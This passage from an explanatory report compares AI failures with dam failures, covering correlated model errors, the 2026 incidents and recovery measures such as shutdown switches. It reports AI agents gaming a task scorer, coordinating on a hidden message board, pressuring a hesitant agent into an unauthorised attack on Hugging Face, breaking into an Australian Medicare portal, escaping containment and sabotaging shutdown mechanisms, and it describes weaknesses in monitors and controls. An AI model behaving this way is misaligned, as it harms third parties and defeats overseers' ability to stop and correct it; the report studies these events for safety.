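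Narayanan and Kapoor's position depends on people keeping permissions narrow, defenders keeping up with attackers, and companies trying a system on unimportant tasks before trusting it with important ones. Those trials also have to reveal the system's faults. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to help, as it did with electricity, whose benefits took nearly 40 years to appear in productivity statistics. They acknowledge that if one agent controlled almost every consumer device, its misbehaviour could destroy data on a catastrophic scale, but they treat this mainly as a reason not to let one company become so powerful. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

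In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say that slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to change how they work. The harm then depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They say that defenders often gain the advantage, since they can search their own systems for flaws and fix them first, but they admit that the early internet worms overturned that advantage for a while. They also expect AI-assisted attacks to put poorly defended systems at real risk, including those of schools, hospitals and power grids. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to their original essay, disputes its claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first making sure it has the right goals.

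The July incidents count against relying on slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor say the risks of AI come from its deployment, but these agents reached real companies during tests, before any customer had given them the work. AISI likewise concludes that capable agents in research settings can cause harm. The incidents also cast doubt on the idea that trials on unimportant tasks will expose dangerous behaviour in time, because here the trials caused the harm. MIRI's engineer also worries that training a model to pass tests for deception can teach it to hide the deception better.

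Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that nobody had enforced least privilege. The agents at Anthropic and AISI got online through an internet connection that people had left open, by mistake in one case and on purpose in the other. Both organizations responded with the kind of measures Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as closer monitoring and, at AISI, tighter control of internet access. Their answer is weaker for the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment.

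The defenders' record is mixed. Automatic checks removed the harmful package and a human reviewer rejected the harmful code, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. But neither of the two breached organizations that Anthropic had reached had noticed the intrusion. AISI says that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

None of this tests MIRI's main claim, which is about systems that can outwit the people and software guarding against them. Both sides would expect today's agents to do limited damage, so seeing limited damage is weak evidence for either. In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves repeatedly, which in 2025 they thought was nowhere close.

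## Testing whether AI systems fail together

Dams fail together when a storm hits many of them or when one breach floods the next dam downstream. A design mistake can also break many dams, though usually at different times. AI systems can share a cause of failure in similar ways. Many copies of a model can receive the same input, one agent can influence others through messages, and different developers can build the same flaw into their models.

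### Copies of one model

Copies of a model share every flaw but get different instructions, tools and inputs. Most models' outputs are also partly random, so even identical requests can produce different answers. In AISI's security exercise, for example, agents running on Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, though all 43 used the same weights.

How many copies of a model fail at once depends on how a trigger reaches them. Suppose a million copies each handle one request a day, and a phrase that appears in one request in 10,000 makes the model delete a file. About 100 copies a day will delete a file, at different times and for unrelated users. If a popular website displays the phrase and every copy reads the site on the same morning, all million copies will delete a file that morning.

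The best-known precedent for AI systems failing together involved ordinary software. The American security company CrowdStrike makes a program that runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks. In early 2024 the company released a version that mistakenly supplied only 20 values to a component that could use 21. This did no harm for months because none of the update files CrowdStrike sent out used the twenty-first value. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a file that did, and computers that received it tried to read memory outside the list and crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost the use of their systems.

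Those 8.5 million were less than 1% of the computers running Windows. The file could only harm machines that had CrowdStrike's program and were online at the time, much as a storm can only break the dams beneath it. But distance and separate management didn't protect these machines, which were spread across the world and belonged to many unrelated organizations. CrowdStrike had sent the file to all its customers at once, and would probably have found the mistake after a few crashes if it had started with a few customers. A developer that runs an AI model on its own machines can also change it for every user at once, whether the change introduces a flaw or fixes one.

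The International AI Safety Report, which a group of experts published in January 2025, warned that AI could create single points of failure of this kind if many organizations came to rely on a few systems. The disruption could be less obvious than a crash. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* gives the example of a leading language model whose biased output distorts hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. People might take much longer to notice because every system would appear to be working.

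### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents attacked a company together. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. On 26 August OpenAI published a detailed account of what followed, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published another the same day with help from Redwood Research, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR's report draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged.

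OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they could all install software from the same server. On 8 July an agent stuck on its task found that it could leave messages on the server by creating folders with text in their names. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using this message board, and eventually about 1,200 were. Much of their work went into finding a way to trick the program that scored the tasks.

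On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent found that uploading a malicious dataset could make Hugging Face's servers reveal unrelated data. After another agent reproduced the method, hundreds dropped other projects to join in. About 700 took part in the attack. According to OpenAI, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data.

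The common trigger for these agents was a task they couldn't complete. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 were 22% of all tasks but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Many were probably impossible, since ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw.

The agents also had shared tendencies. METR found that about 95% of the attackers were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI examined a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that complex cheating and unauthorized communication both became more frequent during the run. Training had reinforced the cheating. Every copy of the research model would have inherited whatever tendencies this produced.

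Many copies even made the same mistake. According to the published description of ExploitGym, a flag counts only if the agent obtained it through the specified flaw. Most agents had already worked out their flags by another method, but they thought this rule applied, so they kept looking for ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent got the flag, so the attack on Hugging Face couldn't improve their scores.

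### What the number of attackers shows

The 700 attackers were about 58% of the 1,200 agents that used the message board, but not all of those agents were active during the attack. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began quickly joined it. But the attackers were at most 3.5% of all the agents OpenAI launched, assuming that "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000.

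These percentages don't measure the chance that a single copy would attack a company on its own. The agents on the board were not a random sample, since most had already gone looking for a way to cheat. They also read the same messages, so their decisions were not independent. If the decisions had been independent, 533 of them would be enough to estimate the joining rate to within about three percentage points. By the formula used earlier for dams, they would be equivalent to only two independent decisions if the correlation between them was 0.5, and to about ten if it was 0.1. Nobody has measured the actual correlation, but the attack is closer to one observation of a group than to 533 observations of separate agents.

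The transcripts show how the agents influenced each other. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway. According to METR, they did so because they expected the board's research to be useful and were generally inclined to help other agents. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of the 30 agents METR picked at random had received work that traced back to it. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorized. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out.

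A year earlier, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) had called this kind of influence "conformity bias" in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. One agent makes an error, others repeat it, and each repetition puts more pressure on the rest to agree, even if none was very confident at first. They list it separately from "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared both a model and a message board, so we can't tell from the size of the attack how much each contributed.

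The history of the boards is better evidence of a shared tendency. OpenAI traces the first message on its package server to 12 May, during training. After agents overloaded the server in early July, the security team rebuilt it, which erased the board. Agents had a new one by 8 July. METR found that a different, less popular board had appeared about five hours before the main one, and staff told its investigators that the models had been improvising such boards since at least May. The erased messages couldn't have taught later agents to make boards, so the tendency probably came from the models' weights.

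Communication also made the agents more capable as a group. Suppose each of 700 agents has a one in a thousand chance of finding a working password on its own. If they share what they find, each has about a 50% chance of getting one, because a single success gives all 700 the password. This is a cascade in which a method spreads instead of water, and it can reach any agent that reads the board. The cascade depended on a shared server but not on identical weights, since agents running on two different models took part. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board.

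The CrowdStrike failure and the Hugging Face attack are evidence of different dangers. CrowdStrike's mistake hit millions of computers at once, in the same way. The Hugging Face attack showed that hundreds of copies of an AI agent can act together against one main target, but not that copies working for hundreds of unrelated customers would all fail on the same day.

### Models from different developers

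An organization worried about relying on one model could use several from different companies. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested how much independence that would provide. They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They measured how much of each model's trading the price gap explained, then compared the unexplained part across models. If the unexplained parts were unrelated, they would tend to cancel out in a group of different models.

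The models' failures were correlated, and more strongly between more capable models. A pair's average capability and whether the same company made both models together explained 48% or 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs, depending on which general benchmark measured capability. Having the same maker had no detectable effect.

This is weak evidence that which company made a model doesn't matter. The study's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. Each model also appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model could affect many of the results.

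Adding more models helps only up to a limit, because their leftovers are correlated. Ross and colleagues put the variance of the leftover at 0.021 for a single model, and calculated that the variance of a group's average cannot fall below 0.010, however large the group. The average correlation is therefore about 0.48. As with correlated dams, the effective number can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, so even a very large group of these models is equivalent to only about two independent ones.

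| Models in the group | Variance if independent | Variance at the measured correlation | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.0105 | 0.0155 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 0.0026 | 0.0114 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 | 2.1 |

The part of a trade that the price gap doesn't explain isn't necessarily a mistake. It may reflect sound reasoning about something else, in which case agreement does no harm. To test how agreement affects a market, the researchers simulated trading in a single stock whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They started with traders who bought and sold at random, then replaced a growing proportion of them with AI agents. The agents in each simulation were copies of one model, from either Anthropic's Claude family or Google's Gemini family.

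When the AI agents had accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as their share of the market grew. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and that agents should trade on a lower value. With only AI agents in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. The trades of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time. With ordinary mixed commentary, all three models' trades had done so every time.

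A false message that reaches everyone can make a group of good traders do worse than a group trading at random. But the comments told the agents what to do, and people given only those comments might have done as badly. The experiment had no human traders for comparison. It also didn't test a market with a mixture of models, though a mixture might not have helped much if every model had read the same comments.

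### Agreement on wrong answers

Studies of test questions, including two from 2025 that Ross and colleagues cite, cover many more models. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Kim and colleagues linked the agreement to shared architectures. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models agree more often on their mistakes, and Ross and colleagues later found the same pattern in trading.

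A high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show that two models share a flaw, because some wrong answers are simply tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this. They ran 38 models five times each on ten sets of test questions and compared all 703 pairs. Ignoring cases where both models were right, they calculated how often the two gave the same wrong answer. The corrected score is

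κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

where A is the observed rate of agreement and E is the rate expected by chance. E depends on how often each of the two models is wrong, and on how often wrong answers from the other 36 models match. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

They also measured how differently the models write, using a compression program, which shortens text by finding repeated patterns. If two models' answers share many patterns, the answers compressed together take up little more space than one model's answers alone. After correcting this measure for how often each character appears, they found an average κ of 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. If the chance rate were 20%, those scores would mean that the models agreed on a wrong answer 33% and 27% of the time.

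So diversity removed only about half of the excess agreement. Diversity in the meaning of the answers made almost no difference, with an average κ of 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least. An organization therefore can't tell whether two models will make different mistakes just by checking whether they say different things. After adjusting for capability and meaning, Tieman and Markou found that pairs with more diverse patterns had less correlated failures on all ten sets of questions, though on six the effect was small enough to be due to chance.

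The correction could leave κ too high or too low. Some questions are hard for every model, which makes two models fail together more often than their overall error rates suggest and raises κ. If all 38 models tend to give the same wrong answer, the method counts much of that agreement as chance, which lowers κ. Yet buying from several developers would do least to prevent a mistake that every model on the market makes.

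The choice of statistic can matter even more. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to give probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single forecaster with some noise.

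The error in this calculation is the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Every model's error on a question therefore contains the same outcome, and this alone makes the errors correlated. Imagine two programs that each answer with a random number between 0 and 1. The variance of such a number is 1/12. If half the questions turn out yes, the variance of the outcomes is 1/4. The correlation between the two programs' errors is then

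(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

Two random number generators would therefore score almost as high as the three models. The models may well share mistakes, but a correlation of 0.77 doesn't show that they do.

Spiro also looked for signs that forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, had begun to copy the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and found none. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. Metaculus users are unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than the models'. People who trust the models more might copy their errors more often.

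### Why separately trained models share flaws

AI models fail together partly because developers train them on much of the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows mathematically when shared data has this effect. Suppose one loan applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group whose good credit looks unusual on paper, and ten lenders train their models on the same 1,000 past applications. The chance that the data includes nobody from the group is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In that case, the data contains no evidence that these applicants are good customers, and all ten models may reject them.

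Retraining the models from different random starting points wouldn't help, because the examples would still be missing from the data. Using five times as much data would cut the chance that the group was missing to 0.7%. If each lender had its own 1,000 applications, the chance that all ten sets lacked the group would be about 1 in 22,000. Retraining can help with errors that come from randomness in the training process, and an applicant turned down by one lender might then have a real second chance with another.

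Models can also inherit flaws from each other. Developers often train a model on the output of a more capable "teacher" model, a method called distillation. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) report in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* that an attacker needs fewer different attacks to compromise a group of models distilled from the same teacher.

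### When one model checks another

Shared flaws are especially dangerous when one AI system is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, analyses this for software that AI writes and AI then tests. Let b be the chance that the builder makes a mistake in a given situation, and t the chance that the tester misses it. The average chance that a mistake gets past both is

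E[b] · E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E[b] and E[t] are the averages over all situations. Cov(b, t), the covariance, is positive if the two tend to fail in the same situations.

For example, suppose an AI system and its tester each fail on 10% of cases. If their failures are unrelated, both fail on 1% of cases. But if all the failures fall in the hardest fifth of cases, where each fails independently half the time, both fail on 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%, of all cases. The tester then misses five times as many of the system's mistakes, even though its average accuracy is the same.

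Human programmers also tend to make mistakes in the same places as one another. In an experiment in the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Ghanem says that two preprints from 2026 repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and also found many common failures. That supports the concern about relying on several AI-written versions of a program, but it doesn't show that the problem is worse with AI than with people.

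Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which the tester misses the builder's own mistakes by the rate at which it misses mistakes planted by somebody else. A ratio of 1 would mean independence, and in the example it would be 5. No one has yet measured this ratio across AI systems that build, defend and attack the same software. Adding a person doesn't necessarily restore independence, because someone who sees the AI's verdict first may agree with it.

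METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had this weakness. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse them, although about 5% of the attackers had been copies of the same model. METR found that the analysing agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an attacker had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies by the analysing agents but wasn't confident it would have detected them. One lesson in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting attacks must be independent of one another.

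### From shared mistakes to simultaneous harm

AI systems that give the same wrong answers won't necessarily cause harm at the same time. If two medical models gave the same wrong dose for a rare drug, a test would record a shared mistake. In hospitals, the mistake could hurt someone only when a patient needed that drug, the model's advice determined the dose, and the pharmacist failed to notice. The injuries would be spread over months, like failures at dams that share a design mistake, so doctors would have a chance to find the problem after the first few injuries.

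The harm would come all at once only if the trigger also reached many systems within a short time, those systems had enough access to do damage, and the safeguards missed the same cases. Financial markets come closest to meeting the first condition, because many traders react to the same news within seconds. The Hugging Face attack met all three conditions, but it involved only copies of two models from one company.

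Tests of separate questions can also understate the danger. They leave out communication, which was central to the attack on Hugging Face. Some test sets, such as Humanity's Last Exam, consist of questions chosen because models got them wrong, but these questions only produce wrong answers. An attacker would search for inputs that make many models do something harmful, so a low rate of agreement on test questions would be weak evidence of how many models one well-designed attack could affect.

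An experiment with agents would be more informative. Researchers could give several hundred copies of a model the same impossible task and the same chance to break a rule in a simulated system. Half the copies would work in isolation, and half would share a message board. If 5% of the isolated copies and 90% of the connected ones broke the rule, communication would be the main cause. If 90% broke it in both groups, the model or the task would be the cause. Because connected copies influence each other, the researchers would need to repeat the experiment with many separate groups. Running it with models from several developers would show whether the same situations lead all of them to harmful actions.

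Investigators could use records from real use to test whether failures already cluster. If failures are independent and average four a day, a day with 20 or more should occur about once in 100 million days. A single such day would be strong evidence of a common cause, provided that the number of users hadn't jumped. Investigators would need incident reports from many organizations, along with which model each organization used and what it allowed that model to do.

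Even with good records, ruling out rare mass failures would take a long time, and developers often replace their models within months. If a model runs for 180 days without a mass failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that such failures happen less than about once every 60 days on average. The next model may have different flaws, so the count has to start again.

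## Judging whether the damage can be stopped and repaired

A failure that has no calculable limit, or that hits many systems at once, may still be bearable if people can stop it and repair the damage. To recover, they have to notice the failure, stop it, undo whatever damage is reversible and rebuild the rest. Recovery depends on people and equipment that the failure did not reach.

### After a dam breaks

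A burst dam is noticed quickly, though people just below it may learn of the danger too late, as at St. Francis. The flood stops on its own once the lake is empty, which took between five and eight hours at Teton. The water then drains away, and rescuers, food and building crews arrive from places that stayed dry.

Outside help does less good when the flood is too large for helpers to cross. In Henan in 1975, water still trapped more than a million people nine days after the Banqiao dam failed. The later deaths from hunger and disease depended on how soon food, clean water and doctors arrived, so the size of the reservoirs did not limit them.

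Damage is hardest to undo when a tailings dam fails. These dams, such as the one that failed at Brumadinho, hold the wet, finely ground waste from a mine. The University of Waterloo summary of the study by Rana and colleagues gives 303 reported tailings dam failures between 1965 and 2020. Of the 285 failures whose effects the researchers classified, 89 caused only local damage, 110 had chemical effects beyond the site, and 86 had both chemical and physical effects beyond it. So 196 failures, or 69%, harmed land or water outside the mine. The true share may be lower, since people are more likely to report a spill that reaches their river.

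These tailings dam failures killed 2,024 people, or six to seven per failure, compared with 64 to 98 per failure of a large reservoir. But floodwater drains away, while mine waste settles in the valley with whatever metals and chemicals it contains. Rana and colleagues call the long-term fate of these deposits a key difference between the two kinds of dam. They also found that releases have grown as mines have produced more waste. A release of at least a million cubic metres now happens about every year and a half, and one of at least five million about every seven years. Even if an engineer can calculate the most waste that a tailings dam could release, people may not be able to clean it up.

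### Correcting every copy at once

Repairing dams is slow because each one is a separate building job. If 1,000 dams share a design mistake and crews can strengthen 50 a year, strengthening them all takes 20 years. A developer that runs an AI model on its own machines can replace it for every user in about a day.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April they began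 restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. The Decoder (2025) reported on 29 April that free users had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day.

OpenAI could easily stop the failure because it controlled the machines and still had the earlier version, but noticing the failure was harder. The company's automated tests had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update beforehand had liked it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. One suspected cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, so asking whether users liked the update was a poor way to detect sycophancy.

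Restoring the old version improved only later conversations. It would not have restored the job of someone who had quit over the weekend on the model's encouragement. The correction could reach everyone within a day because the faulty update had reached everyone just as fast.

### The training pauses of August and September 2026

Developers can also stop work on unreleased models. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold then, while the company tested its safeguards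 on a smaller scale. Other research continued, some of it under new controls.

Under the August post's rule for emergencies, the monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams if it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

About a month later, on 20 September, a research model found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet and used it to consult an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an alert went out within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company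 as saying the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most capable models. It decided to abandon the training run of the model involved and start a new one. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that work resumed on 1 October. Before resuming, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet. The company says it fixed these flaws and found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

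Outsiders have not confirmed all of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had also found several weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

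One flaw that OpenAI's agents found was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but they had not released a new version. Users who waited for official releases therefore went without the correction for months. Even after a release, each user has to install it, which is much slower than replacing a model on one company's machines.

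In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system meant to prevent a repeat of the September delay. Each research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model uses Control Room to check whether that job still has permission to continue. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that within 35 seconds of a stop order, the job can no longer get output from the model. The stop doesn't depend on the job's own code. If Control Room breaks down, every request is refused.

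Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on how quickly the damage grows. If it doubles every d seconds, a delay of T seconds multiplies it by

2^(T/d)

Damage that doubles every hour grows by less than 1% in 35 seconds, but it would have grown 5.7-fold in the two and a half hours in September. The Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, so it would have grown 17-fold in 35 seconds and infected almost all its targets before a 15-minute alert went out. The 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for the system.

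As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has halted all development. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, although employees of both companies told the news site Axios that some unreleased models had become harder to control. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next leading model from November to January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company would extend it if its safety work fell behind. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

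### The Medicare portal and the cost of noticing late

In all these cases somebody noticed the failure within days or even minutes. An intrusion into an Australian government website went unnoticed for nearly two months. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. After one health agency's site refused it some data, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It copied unpublished statistics and read internal files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages released to parliament:

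| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirmed the flaw | 88 |
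| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials had heard by about this date | 92 |
| 24 September | The government told the public | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach only by looking back through billions of training and test runs. It then took four weeks to send an email to an address for tip-offs from the public. The government hadn't noticed the breach either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government ordered an investigation into why.

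The harm was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor", and OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had opened patients' records or kept a way back in. The minister responsible asked for the data to be moved from the old portal to a better-protected one. But the same delay in discovering the breach could make a worse one impossible to repair. If an agent had quietly altered records and the agency kept its backups for 30 days, no clean copy would have been left by the time anyone looked.

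Some leaks can be contained by making the leaked information useless, which is possible with a password but not with a patient's medical history. Another OpenAI model published a researcher's GitHub token, a kind of password, in a public code repository. Nobody can be sure of deleting every copy, but the token's owner can cancel it, which makes all the copies useless.

Reporting has since become faster, at least in one case. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests and told the state of New South Wales within 48 hours about another case of improper access. Since July, the company has informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Australia plans to require immediate reports by law, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome this. Computertrends'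 *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that until then, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer can withdraw a model only from machines it controls. Once it has published the weights, a correction reaches only the people who choose to install it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as a reason for delaying the company's open model in the summer of 2025, according to *Techcrunch*, Liberal.gr's Greek report on the announcement. Theft of the weights has the same effect as publication, which is one reason Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated computers.

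Asking people to delete their copies of an AI model would not work as a recall. Suppose 1,000 people have downloaded the model and each has a 99% chance of deleting it on request. On average, ten copies would survive, and the chance that all the copies were deleted would be about 1 in 23,000.

The harm those ten copies can do depends on the failure. If the model gives bad medical advice by accident, deleting 99% of the copies removes most of the harm. But if it can help someone plan an attack, the deletions may remove little of the harm, because people planning attacks are the least likely to delete their copies.

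The harm from a published model isn't always permanent, even though its weights are. If the model is good at exploiting a certain flaw in software, the software's owners can fix the flaw, and the model can no longer be used to exploit it. This works less well for dangers that nobody can fix so quickly, such as instructions for making a weapon. Australia plans compulsory assessments of open models. These do the most good before release, while the developer can still decide not to publish.

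### The argument that no helper would be left

Every repair described so far depended on people whom the failure had not disabled. Yudkowsky's argument about superintelligence assumes a failure that leaves nobody able to help. For an AI system to cause one by resisting correction, all of the following would have to be true:

1. The system does serious harm that people want to stop.
2. It is able to prevent them, for instance by hiding its actions, running copies of itself elsewhere or disabling the controls.
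3. It uses that ability, because being stopped would keep it from reaching its goal.
4. Nobody outside its reach is strong enough to stop it.
5. The harm is permanent, or keeps growing until it is.

The argument also holds if the system doesn't resist. A failure might disable the responders' tools by accident, as the CrowdStrike update did when it left computers unable to start and download the corrected file. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, which they could do because the repairs didn't depend on those computers working. Companies that hand their security work to AI may have fewer ways to respond without it. OpenAI wrote in August that it expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. If the defending models share a flaw with the ones they guard, that flaw could both cause the failure and disable the response.

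Most replies to the argument attack the claim that a system could prevent people from stopping it. Some models have tried to do so in tests. Windows Central's *Elon Musk "concerned" by ChatGPT ignoring 7 shutdown commands in a row* (2025) describes an experiment by the research firm Palisade in which several OpenAI models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. But disabling a shutdown mechanism in a test is far easier than keeping a data centre running after its operators cut the power. Control Room also puts the off switch outside the job it is meant to stop, so an agent that ignored the order would get no more output from the model.

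An off switch also has limits. Refusing every request when Control Room breaks down protects against an outage, but it wouldn't help if an intruder took over the system and kept approving requests. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, wants off switches built into the machines. In TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, he points out that current safety work relies on software and assumes people can pull the plug. A bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. None of these measures would stop a copy of a model running on somebody else's computers.

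Critics also doubt that an AI system would want to resist shutdown. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, and some agents in the 2026 incidents stopped or stayed out when they recognized that an action was wrong. Many others recognized this but kept trying to finish their task, and they didn't need a wish to survive or gain power to do so. The premise about motive requires only that shutdown would interfere with the task.

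The claim that nobody outside could help is harder to establish. The failure would have to leave the company, its competitors, governments and people who can work without computers all unable to respond. But these groups may not be fully independent, since many of them use the same software and similar models.

Carlsmith replies that developers can learn from failures that people survive. The events of 2026 give him some support. A shutdown that failed in September led to a new shutdown system in November, and the slow report about Medicare led to a much faster one. But these repairs all involved systems that people could still stop by hand. Yudkowsky worries that lessons from such systems won't apply to one that can outwit its operators. OpenAI itself warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. The 2026 incidents are therefore good evidence that today's failures are recoverable,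 but weak evidence about much more capable systems.

### Checking for recovery in advance

An operator can check many of the conditions for recovery before anything goes wrong, much as a dam's owner can test the gates and warning sirens.

| Condition for recovery | How to check it beforehand | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices in time | Stage harmless incidents without telling the monitoring staff, and time the alarm | A real failure may look like nothing anyone has staged |
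| The operator can stop every copy | List the machines that hold the weights, then order a shutdown, including one with the automatic system disabled | Someone may have stolen a copy |
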